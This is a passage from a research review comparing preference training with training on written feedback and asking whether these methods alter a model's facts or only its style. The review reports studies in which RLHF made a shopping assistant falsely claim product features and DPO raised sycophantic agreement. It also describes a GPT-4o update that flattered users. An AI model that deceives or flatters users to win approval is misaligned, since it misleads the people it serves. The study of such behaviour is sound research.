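Other work also suggests that preference training acts strongly on style. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two small Gemma models and trained an add-on that could only strengthen or weaken features a sparse autoencoder had found at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy.

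The researchers then switched off parts of the add-on to see which ones helped it fit the preferences. In the smaller model, removing its changes to style features, such as formatting and punctuation, raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Removing its changes to features for concepts such as honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. The gap was smaller in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the concept changes.

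They also trained new add-ons that couldn't use style features. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger. This fits the idea that style can come at the expense of truth, but a feature for honesty is different from a stored fact, and the add-ons were poor substitutes for ordinary training. The larger model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2% with the standard add-on, and recovered only to 5.6% with the one that couldn't use style features.

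Evidence about stored facts is more reassuring. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for where models store facts before and after post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including preference training. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and recorded its internal states. Then they gave it a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France," and replaced one internal state at a time with the recorded version. If a replacement moved the model's answer from false to true, that location helped store the fact.

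The resulting maps were almost identical before and after post-training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations ranged from 0.98 to more than 0.99 across seven datasets. Internal states from the original model usually worked when Du and colleagues inserted them into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that post-training adds new representations while keeping the old ones usable. But these results are averages over simple statements, and some individual facts could disappear even if the map of where facts are stored stayed the same.

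In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted how many individual answers changed from right to wrong, because gains on other questions can hide losses in an average score. They also corrected for guessing, since two models that answered yes-or-no questions at random would otherwise appear to show 25% forgetting. They found low to moderate forgetting overall after instruction tuning, with more of it in questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. Harmon and colleagues note that a lost answer may mean only that the model no longer produces the fact when asked.

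Most of these comparisons combine preference training with other stages. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) gives scores for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, immediately before and after DPO. Accuracy on science exam questions rose from 36.0% to 40.2%, and on a test of common sense from 62.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 17.9% to 16.1%. These scores show no sign of broad damage, but the AToKE results show that such benchmarks can miss the loss of particular facts.

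Preference training can also make errors harder to spot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested successive versions of Tülu 3, another open model, on 22,267 factual questions. After DPO, the model answered 2.8% of the questions wrongly with at least 95% confidence, up from 1.2% before. Confident correct answers also rose, from 13.3% to 21.3%, so the share of confident answers that were wrong went from about 8% to 12%. A later training stage that used automatic checks instead of preferences increased confident errors again, so the problem isn't specific to preference labels.

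These errors needn't involve forgetting. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states and found no sign that the model retained the right answer when it was confidently wrong. In many cases the model may never have stored the fact, and training may only have made its guess more confident. Written reasons couldn't preserve a fact the model never learned, though they might help it learn to admit doubt.

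In experiments by Huang and colleagues, repeated training on the same preference pairs lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth. When they limited how far the loss could separate the chosen and rejected answers, accuracy stayed at 47.6% with the same labels. As on QuALITY, much of the damage came from training too hard. The paper's comparisons with the original pretrained models are less useful because its tables are inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

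### When approval rewards false claims

A model can have the relevant fact and still say something else. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The assistant's prompt contained details about three products, but the user could see only their prices. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted.

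When the Llama-3-8B assistant had information showing that a product lacked a feature, it claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterward. When its information didn't cover the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating.

Liang and colleagues also gave the assistant multiple-choice questions about the products and used its answer probabilities as a measure of its internal beliefs. These beliefs changed much less than its claims. The correlation between the two weakened, with the paper's measure of indifference to truth rising by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. The facts were in the prompt, so the experiment did not test whether RLHF erases facts from the weights. It shows that rewarding approval can weaken the link between what a model says and information it can still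 use.

The assistant also made more statements that were true but misleading, and the estimated harm of such a statement to the quality of users' decisions nearly doubled after RLHF.

Similar behavior can come from preference data that no human rated. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user to please them) more than doubled after DPO. Half of the main preference data paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one. Training only on those pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

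The best-known case in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

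The ratings weren't the only possible cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI didn't report factual accuracy before and after the update. Before restoring the previous version, OpenAI reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, which suggests that at least part of the problem was in how the model responded rather than in what it stored.

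The new model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers' comments.

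## Does training a model on written reasons change its framing and leave its facts alone?

In the two models that lost the most accuracy on AToKE, more than 85% of the answers that DPO made less likely were correct. Each label applied to a whole answer, so the loss penalized the whole answer. A written reason can identify the faulty part, and training might then change only that part.

Suppose a rater reads answer A ("No. Colds are viral. Anyone could look this up.") and comments, "right, but rude." Ideally, training would remove the rudeness and keep the claim. Whether it does depends on how the training method uses the comment to update the model. Some methods have a model revise the answer and then train the policy on the revision. Others train the policy to write answers that would earn a particular comment, to predict the comment, or to avoid the phrases the rater criticized.

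### Imitating a revision

The oldest of these methods is imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed from the team's smaller 2022 experiment. Given the rater's comment, a language model writes five revisions of the first answer. A second step picks one of them, $y'$, and fine-tuning then maximizes

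$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

The comment doesn't appear in this formula. It was used earlier to shape the revised answer $y'$, which the policy learns to give when shown only the question.

For answer A, the reviser might write something like C. C repeats A's claim in kinder words, and training on C never lowers the probability of "Colds are viral", whereas DPO does when a rater prefers B. But the update raises the probability of everything in C, including the advice about rest, which the reviser added and which was in neither A nor the comment.

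The selection step does little to stop a revision from changing a claim. It prompts a language model to judge whether each revision incorporates the feedback, then keeps the one with the highest probability of "yes". Answer B, which is kind but false, could pass that check as easily as answer C.

For the main experiment, annotators read machine-written summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts and commented on the most important fault in each. About 77% of the comments concerned coverage and only 16% accuracy. Writing a comment took about three minutes, compared with one minute for choosing the better of two summaries. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on summaries revised using these comments. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on human summaries.

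The best result, 50.8%, came from combining comments with preference labels. The ILF model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on preference labels chose one. The same selection method also beat ILF alone when the model writing the summaries had no ILF training. The two kinds of feedback seem to complement each other, and the labels weren't the weaker of the two. Evaluators ranked the summaries on overall quality, so these figures don't measure whether the summaries became more accurate.

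### Revision with a reward

A method called RLTF-SD (reinforcement learning from text feedback, by self-distillation) brings revision into reinforcement learning. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the critic was a Qwen3 model nearly 30 times as large. The policy writes several answers to a question, the critic comments on each in under 200 words, and the policy revises them. Each revision $y'$ then contributes

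$$\big(r(x,y') - \bar r_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

to the update, where $r(x,y')$ is the scalar reward for the revision and $\bar r_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If a revision scores above that average, the policy becomes more likely to write it straight away, without any comment.

Subtracting the first attempts' average reward matters because the more usual choice, subtracting the revisions' own average, can stall training. Suppose the comments are so useful that 95% of revisions are correct, and the policy writes eight revisions per question. All eight will be correct 66% of the time. Each reward then equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from those correct revisions.

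RLTF-SD therefore uses comments alongside a scalar reward. The comment influences what the policy writes on its second try, and the reward determines whether training reinforces that answer. If the reward measured only kindness, the comment "right, but rude" could lead the policy to write B, and training would reinforce B's false claim.

The scalar baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Song and colleagues also trained a version of GRPO that received the critic's comments and revised its answers, but had no special objective for teaching the model to make the same improvements on its first attempt. The table shows how well each model did on its first attempt after training, without comments. RLTF-FM is a variant that predicts the comments.

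| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with comments | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories, 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
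| WritingBench (1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth, but modest in math. On Binary Matrix, the new objectives added little because GRPO with comments already reached 0.950.

None of these tests measures factual knowledge separately from quality. The puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, and a language model scored the writing. A policy could therefore double its score on Knights and Knaves while losing factual knowledge.

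To check whether the content of the comments mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect". RLTF-SD then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so a bare verdict evidently isn't enough. But the full comments add two things to the verdict, an explanation of what went wrong and, often, part of the solution. In one Shortest Path example, the policy had to find a route through a grid, and the critic listed every cell on the correct route.

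### Comparing predictions word by word

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, leave out the written revision. Their method, SDPO, shows the policy the comment and asks how it would now have predicted each token of its original answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})]\big)$$

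where $c$ is the comment and sg means that training treats the second distribution as fixed. The policy that has seen the comment acts as the teacher, and the policy that hasn't seen it learns to match the teacher's predictions. The signal at each token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

On answer A, this could work almost ideally. Suppose that after "Colds are viral." the policy gives "Anyone" a probability of 0.20, and that seeing "right, but rude" cuts this to 0.02. The signal is $\log(0.02/0.20) = -2.3$, a strong push downward. If "viral" has a probability of 0.90 with or without the comment, the signal there is zero. (The word's probability may still shift a little, because all tokens share the same weights.)

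The first word of A is a harder case because "No" states the fact but also sounds curt, so the teacher might well give "Sorry" a higher probability. Training would then move probability from "No" to "Sorry", which is how both B and C begin. This comment doesn't directly train what comes after "Sorry you feel so rough!", because SDPO compares predictions only along the answer the policy wrote. If the policy continues as in B next time, a rater has to catch the error then.

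An example from Hübotter and colleagues shows how local the training signal can be. They asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then gave it the comment "Don't include n." The teacher disagreed mainly on the few tokens that set the end of the range. But the original code was a fair answer to the question as worded, so the teacher's corrections reflected the comment, not a check of whether it was right. If a rater wrote "wrong, antibiotics do clear up colds," the same process might make a true claim false just as precisely.

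The main test of written feedback used error messages and failed tests from 131 programming problems. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. A version of SDPO that averaged its signals into one number per answer did worse than the full method but better than GRPO, so both the information in the feedback and its precise placement within each answer seem to have helped.

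Some of SDPO's advantage comes from the policy's own successful attempts rather than from explanations. If the policy had already solved a problem in another attempt, the teacher also saw that solution. Training with the error messages alone reached 39.9%, with the policy's own solutions alone 42.6%, and with both 48.3%. On science questions and a tool-use task, which had no written comments, SDPO learned from successful attempts and still averaged 70.2%, compared with GRPO's 66.6%.

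### Conditioning on the comment

Luo and colleagues put the comment into the prompt. Their feedback-conditional policy learns to produce an answer given both the question and the comment that the answer received, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

With enough data, the policy approaches

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

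where $p(c \mid x,y)$ is the probability that a rater would write comment $c$ about answer $y$. After training, a developer puts a favorable comment in the prompt and the policy writes the sort of answer that tends to earn it.

In the antibiotics example, the data could pair A with "right, but rude" and B with "kind, but wrong". Nobody would need to write C. If the model has learned what each half of these comments refers to, asking for an answer that is "right and kind" should produce something like C.

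The policy can only learn which answers raters call correct, so their mistakes can change the facts it states. Suppose the reference policy writes A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. Raters call C "right and kind" in 90% of cases and never say this of A. If only 2% of raters say it of B, the formula shows that the policy conditioned on that comment writes C 92% of the time. If 30% of raters believe antibiotics work for colds and say it of B, the policy writes B 57% of the time.

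GPT-5-nano wrote comments on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers and also gave the scalar scores for the GRPO baseline, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The first stage of training raised average accuracy on five math tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than fine-tuning on correct answers alone (30.4%). In a second stage, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote answers conditioned on favorable comments, received new comments on them, and trained on those. Accuracy reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. Written comments did about as well as scores here, which does not show a general advantage.

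### Predicting the fault

RLTF-FM adds a second task to reinforcement learning. Besides earning reward, the policy has to predict what the critic will write about its answer:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\big]$$

$J$ is the expected scalar reward over both attempts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. After answer A, the policy learns to predict "right, but rude". Like Just and colleagues' loss, this prediction task can make the policy's own answers more polite only through what predicting and answering share inside the model.

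Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this might help, based on an idealized early stage of training. If a model solves a share $\varepsilon$ of its problems, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate the direction of an update reliably from rewards alone. Their model initially solved 5.8% of Knights and Knaves puzzles and 0.1% of Binary Matrix puzzles, which would mean roughly 17 and 1,000 attempts. Every comment on a failed answer provides a signal, and under the paper's assumptions these comments change parts of the model's internal representation that rare successes hardly affect. This may explain the faster learning, but it doesn't show that facts stay intact, since they could be stored in the parts that change.

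Training a model only to predict comments, without a reward, can make it much less accurate. When Luo and colleagues trained one version of their model only to write GPT-5-nano's comments, its average math accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They attributed the drop to the comments being short and general, whereas others had succeeded with the method using detailed critiques.

Just and colleagues' method, Rationale-DPO, adds a similar prediction task to DPO without changing the DPO term. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote reasons for up to 12,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o compared the DPO and Rationale-DPO models' answers with those of a model trained only to imitate good answers. On Orca, ordinary DPO leveled off at a win rate of about 60% after 9,000 pairs. Rationale-DPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%.

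The reasons strongly affected framing. After training on Orca, the rationale-DPO model's answers were less than a fifth as long as the DPO model's, and on UltraFeedback they were about a third shorter. The model also learned faster from general reasons than from detailed ones. Just and colleagues suggest this is because general reasons repeat the same few qualities, such as clarity, conciseness and directness. All three concern presentation, so the reasons may have worked partly as repeated instructions about style.

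### Locating the fault

*Text2Grad* takes the idea of a local correction most literally. In this method, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, tested on summaries, code and general questions, a reward model writes a critique and then lists the good and bad phrases in the answer. Each token in a good phrase scores +1, each token in a bad phrase scores −1, and the rest score 0. With $\delta_t$ for the score of token $t$, the basic update is

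$$\sum_t \delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For A, "Colds are viral" would score +1 and "Anyone could look this up" −1, which seems to be exactly what the rater wanted.

The full algorithm, however, also gives each token credit or blame for what follows it. In the paper's simplified analysis, a token's total is its own score plus all later scores, discounted by about 5% per token. Treating words as tokens, "viral" gets +1 for itself and −4.3 for the five rude words after it, a total of −3.3. Training would then make the true word less likely because of the sentence that follows. The full algorithm reduces this effect by subtracting a learned estimate of the scores still to come. How much that helps A depends on whether the estimate predicts the low scores from the rude words.

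The reward model also has trouble finding the faults. On UltraFeedback, it marked only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad, and only 46% of the tokens it marked were ones GPT-4o had marked. For every 100 bad tokens, it would correctly penalize 22 and wrongly penalize about 26 others. It did much better on code, where it found 71% of the bad tokens with 84% precision. Code errors tend to be in a specific place, while a condescending tone can run through a whole answer.

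An omission has no location in the summary. In one of the paper's examples, a summary is criticized for leaving out a writer's worry about rejection, but the phrases marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are in the summary. This example is typical of the data because the summarization test used posts collected by Scheurer and colleagues, where coverage was the main complaint.

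Text2Grad still beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a scalar reward. It scored 34.7 to PPO's 32.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and averaged 66.1% to PPO's 62.5% on programming problems. When GPT-4o marked phrases for the training data without first reasoning in writing about the answer, the resulting policies did worse than PPO on both tests, scoring 28.6 on AlpacaEval and 59.2% on programming. This is some of the best evidence that writing a reason improves the marks. But the annotator was a language model, and the policy received only numbers. A supporter of well-designed scores could accept the result and conclude that developers should ask for explanations when collecting scores.

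### Facts that come from the reviser

When training on revisions improves a policy, the rater's comment may account for only part of the improvement. Scheurer and colleagues measured this by having the model revise summaries without seeing any comment. Evaluators compared these revisions with the original summaries and judged whether each revision fixed the fault the annotator considered most important.

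| Revision | Preferred to the original | Fixed the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The model fixed nearly a third of the faults without being told what they were. If 50% means no improvement, revising without a comment produced about two thirds of the gain from revising with one. The comment clearly helped with the fault it described but contributed much less to overall quality.

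The reviser can fix errors that the rater's comment didn't mention, which is a serious confound for a study of facts. Suppose a policy used to say that antibiotics work on viruses but stops after training on revisions. The rater's comment may have corrected the claim, or the rater may have commented only on the length and the reviser fixed the error unprompted. In the second case, someone who compared this policy with one trained on preference labels would credit the written comments with knowledge that came from the reviser.

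A strong critic makes the problem worse. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned from the comments of a 235-billion-parameter model, while the GRPO baseline had no such teacher. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model passing on its abilities. This is less of a concern for SDPO because the policy is its own teacher, but its existing knowledge can still enter through its predictions. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and that SDPO did worse than GRPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model evidently needs to be fairly capable to make good use of comments on its own mistakes.

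The reviser can add useful facts, such as the advice about rest in C. But a reviser that wrongly treats antibiotics as a remedy for colds could just as easily produce B from the comment "right, but rude", and the comment, though accurate, wouldn't prevent it.

### Changes that the comment never mentioned

Revision can also alter parts of an answer that nobody criticized. Many of the people who revised answers for HelpSteer3 at first made whatever changes they thought necessary. Song and colleagues tell the policy to write a fresh solution to the original problem and not to refer to its previous attempt. That makes sense for a puzzle with a wrong answer, but if an answer was correct and only rude, the policy has to write the facts out again from scratch, which makes such changes more likely.

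One of their examples shows that a revision may follow a comment only loosely. The critic's comment described the policy's reasoning about a Knights and Knaves puzzle as circular and suggested a truth table. The revision mentions a truth table but never builds one, then lists the correct roles for all five characters. Because the final answer is right, the whole text earns a high reward, including several steps of empty reasoning that the comment hadn't suggested.

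The simplest direct test for unrequested changes is the word-removal task of Scheurer and colleagues. They prompted the model to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and leave it "otherwise unchanged". Only an exact match with the target sentence counted, so a revision failed if it altered anything else. The largest GPT-3 model's low score therefore combines failures to remove the offensive words with changes to other words. Exact matching can't test whether a reframed answer keeps its facts, though, because a kinder answer has to use different words.

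Luo and colleagues provide stronger evidence, although they were studying something else. They tested their trained policy on MATH500 with different comments to aim for, three of which described a correct answer.

| Comment in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct and clear, but with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% |

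The policy followed the comments' descriptions of style, but its accuracy fell by 7 points when the comment mentioned verbosity and by nearly 15 when it mentioned unnecessary code. Twice as many answers contained code with the verbosity comment, even though that comment didn't mention code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a comparison model not trained for this task, hardly reacted to the comments, and its accuracy stayed between 76% and 78%.

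This probably happened because these qualities went together in the training data. If answers that drew complaints about extra code were also wrong more often, a policy prompted to produce one flaw would tend to produce the other, even with the word "correct" in the prompt. Preference labels have the same problem with correlated qualities, and putting the judgment into words didn't remove it. The experiment tested mathematical reasoning, not stored facts. Accuracy fell when the prompt asked for worse style, which doesn't show that asking for better style would do similar harm.

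In a related problem during training, answers became shorter each round and training grew unstable when the favorable comments included praise for being concise. Luo and colleagues had to filter out comments about length. They note that solving math problems reliably seems to require written-out reasoning, so a comment that sounds like it is about framing can remove reasoning the model needs to answer correctly. The same may hold for facts, since models often recall more of them when they can reason first.

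Training on content can also change framing. SDPO rewarded correct answers on science questions and tool use, with no comments on style, yet its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry experiment, they were 11 times shorter and also more accurate. Most users would probably be pleased with the shorter answers.

How far a policy moves overall is another rough indicator. Scheurer and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 on revisions shifted its output distribution further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than fine-tuning on human summaries did. They had expected the opposite, because a model wrote the revisions. KL divergence increases with changes in tone as well as changes in claims, so the larger shift doesn't show that any facts changed. It does suggest that learning from comments isn't automatically a small, targeted correction.

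### Tests of factual knowledge

Several of these studies include a test that depends partly on knowledge, separate from the quality scores. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Study and test | Before training | Scores or labels | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Luo and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 49.7 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Wang and colleagues (Text2Grad), ARC-Challenge | 80.5 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
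| Just and colleagues, TriviaQA after Orca | – | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Just and colleagues, TriviaQA after UltraFeedback | – | 31.5 | 33.1 |

MMLU-Pro consists of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Both require reasoning as well as knowledge, so better reasoning could hide the loss of some facts. Within that limit, the three studies that report a score from before training show no broad damage from written feedback and little damage from scalar rewards. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the strongest scalar method, which fine-tuned on correct answers and then applied GRPO, did slightly better than written comments.

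Hübotter and colleagues' result is the most relevant to side effects because they trained on programming and tested on other tasks. MMLU-Pro scores hardly changed with SDPO or GRPO, but creative writing scores fell from 13.7 to 11.1 with SDPO and to 10.8 with GRPO. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful revisions, which is closer to ILF, lowered creative writing to 8.9 and MMLU-Pro to 61.9. In this experiment, knowledge declined less than style, and matching the teacher's predictions token by token had milder side effects than imitating its complete answers. But the comments were error messages from a computer, so the experiment did not test feedback such as "right, but rude".

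Just and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the comparison this question needs. Both models learned from the same preference pairs, but only one also learned from written reasons. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts much more directly than the other benchmarks do, the model trained with reasons scored 0.8 points higher after training on Orca and 1.6 points higher after training on UltraFeedback. Its answers also became much shorter, and GPT-4o preferred them. Advocates of written reasons would predict roughly this pattern, with a large change in framing and no sign of worse factual recall.

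It falls short of a real test. A language model wrote the reasons after seeing which answer had won, so they may not match what any rater thought, and they weren't limited to faults of framing. The researchers compared the two trained models only with each other, which can't show whether either lost facts during training. The differences are also small enough that a second training run might reverse them.

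TriviaQA gives credit for an exact match with an accepted answer, so a model that surrounds the right name with extra words can lose the point. The model trained on labels alone was by far the wordier of the two, so it may have recalled just as many facts but failed to state them in the required form.

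## Do reward models trained on reasons judge facts rather than style?

A policy that learns from revised answers can pick up facts, and mistakes, from whoever revised them. Developers can avoid this by training the reward model on the raters' reasons and leaving the rest of RLHF as it is. The policy still receives only a number, but a reward model trained on many comments like "B is friendlier, but it is wrong" might learn to mark down false claims in answers that no rater has seen.

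A reward model can be better in three ways. It can be more accurate, agreeing with raters more often about which of two answers is better. It can be more robust, staying accurate while a policy is trained to score highly on it. Or it can attend to facts over style, scoring a true answer higher than a false one even when the false one looks more attractive. Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, if the true answers in a test set also tend to be well organized, a reward model can do well on the test by rewarding organization alone.

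### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Most recent work on this question uses generative reward models, which are language models that write a comparison of two answers and then name the better one. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the rater's label. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a random guess earns the reward half the time, whereas bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number in a math problem.

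*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give bad reasons for correct verdicts. It compared the models' critiques with those human raters had written for HelpSteer3. Among correct verdicts, the critique failed to match the rater's main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model built to judge answers.

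In one example, a rater compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution and preferred the first because the second had historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The reward model also chose the first answer, but it wrote that both were factually correct and praised the first one's structure. Training on verdicts alone would fully reward this judgment, and the model would learn to look for structure.

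The raters' reasons also made bad critiques easier to catch. The researchers labeled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and tested whether language models could tell them apart. GPT-5 mini got 49% right when it judged the critiques directly, and 86% when it compared them with the rater's main points. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. Although the sample is very small, both improvements are large.

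### Matching reasons one to one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this kind of comparison into a score they call rationale consistency. They had GPT-5 split the raters' comments on each of 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3 into separate points. It kept specific criticisms, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks and points on which the raters contradicted each other. Each pair then had three to seven points.

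The model under test then lists its own reasons, usually five, in order of importance, and gives its verdict. A second language model compares every human point $i$ with every model reason $j$ and gives the match a score $s_{ij}$. The score is 1 if the reason makes the same criticism with the same key details, and 0 if the criticism is missing, contradicted or too vague to locate. Over $N$ pairs of answers, rationale consistency is

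$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} s_{ij}$$

where $H_k$ is the set of human points for pair $k$. $M$ is a one-to-one matching, in which each human point and each model reason appears at most once. Without that restriction, a model could write "A ignores the instructions" and get credit for several specific criticisms.

In their main example, a user asks for ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A gives four slogans with hashtags. Answer B gives three labeled options under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The raters preferred B and made four points:

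- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad.
- A's slogans run over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, because B mentions the character limit, uses emoji and labels its options clearly. None of these reasons matches a human point, so its rationale consistency is 0. The larger o3 also chose B, after checking the lengths and finding that at least two of A's slogans had 110 to 120 characters. It also identified B's missing product name but treated it as the lesser fault. Its rationale consistency is 0.75, with three matches out of four. Both models would get full marks if only their verdicts were scored.

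The example reflects a pattern across all 1,000 pairs, where o3 and o3-mini agreed with the raters' verdicts about equally often but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The score measures the share of the raters' points that a model finds, so 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of the model's reasons were wrong. A model gets no credit for spotting a factual error that every rater missed.

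The score seems stable. Two language models gave nearly identical results when they did the matching, and the ranking of models stayed much the same on creative-writing pairs from another group of annotators.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with the product of two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}, \qquad R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

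$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the raters' and 0 if it doesn't. In the second formula, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. This rewards the model for putting the important reasons first. With four human points, three matches at the top of the list give a score of 0.75. If the same three reasons come third, fourth and fifth, the score is 0.36.

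Because the scores are multiplied, o3-mini's judgment of the ads would receive no reward, the same as a wrong verdict. The researchers also tried a weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on reasons. It averaged slightly higher on benchmarks, at 85.5% against 84.6% for the product, but the model's stated reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the product. That makes sense, since under the weighted sum a model could list all the right reasons, choose the wrong answer, and still receive a reward of 0.8.

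The comparison with ordinary training is unusually well controlled because both versions used the same data and training procedure and differed only in whether the reward included the reasons. The benchmark figures in the table are for the larger of the two trained Qwen models.

| Measure | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
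| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge questions | – | 65.6% | 73.4% |

Training on verdicts alone made the models' reasons less consistent with the raters' than before training. Adding reasons to the reward raised consistency well above the starting level on HelpSteer3, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, which wasn't in the training data.

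During training, the two versions matched the raters' verdicts about equally often. The advantage of reasons appeared on new tests, especially JudgeBench, which uses hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, math and code. The smaller model improved even more there, from 70.0% to 79.1%. The identification argument for written reasons predicts this.

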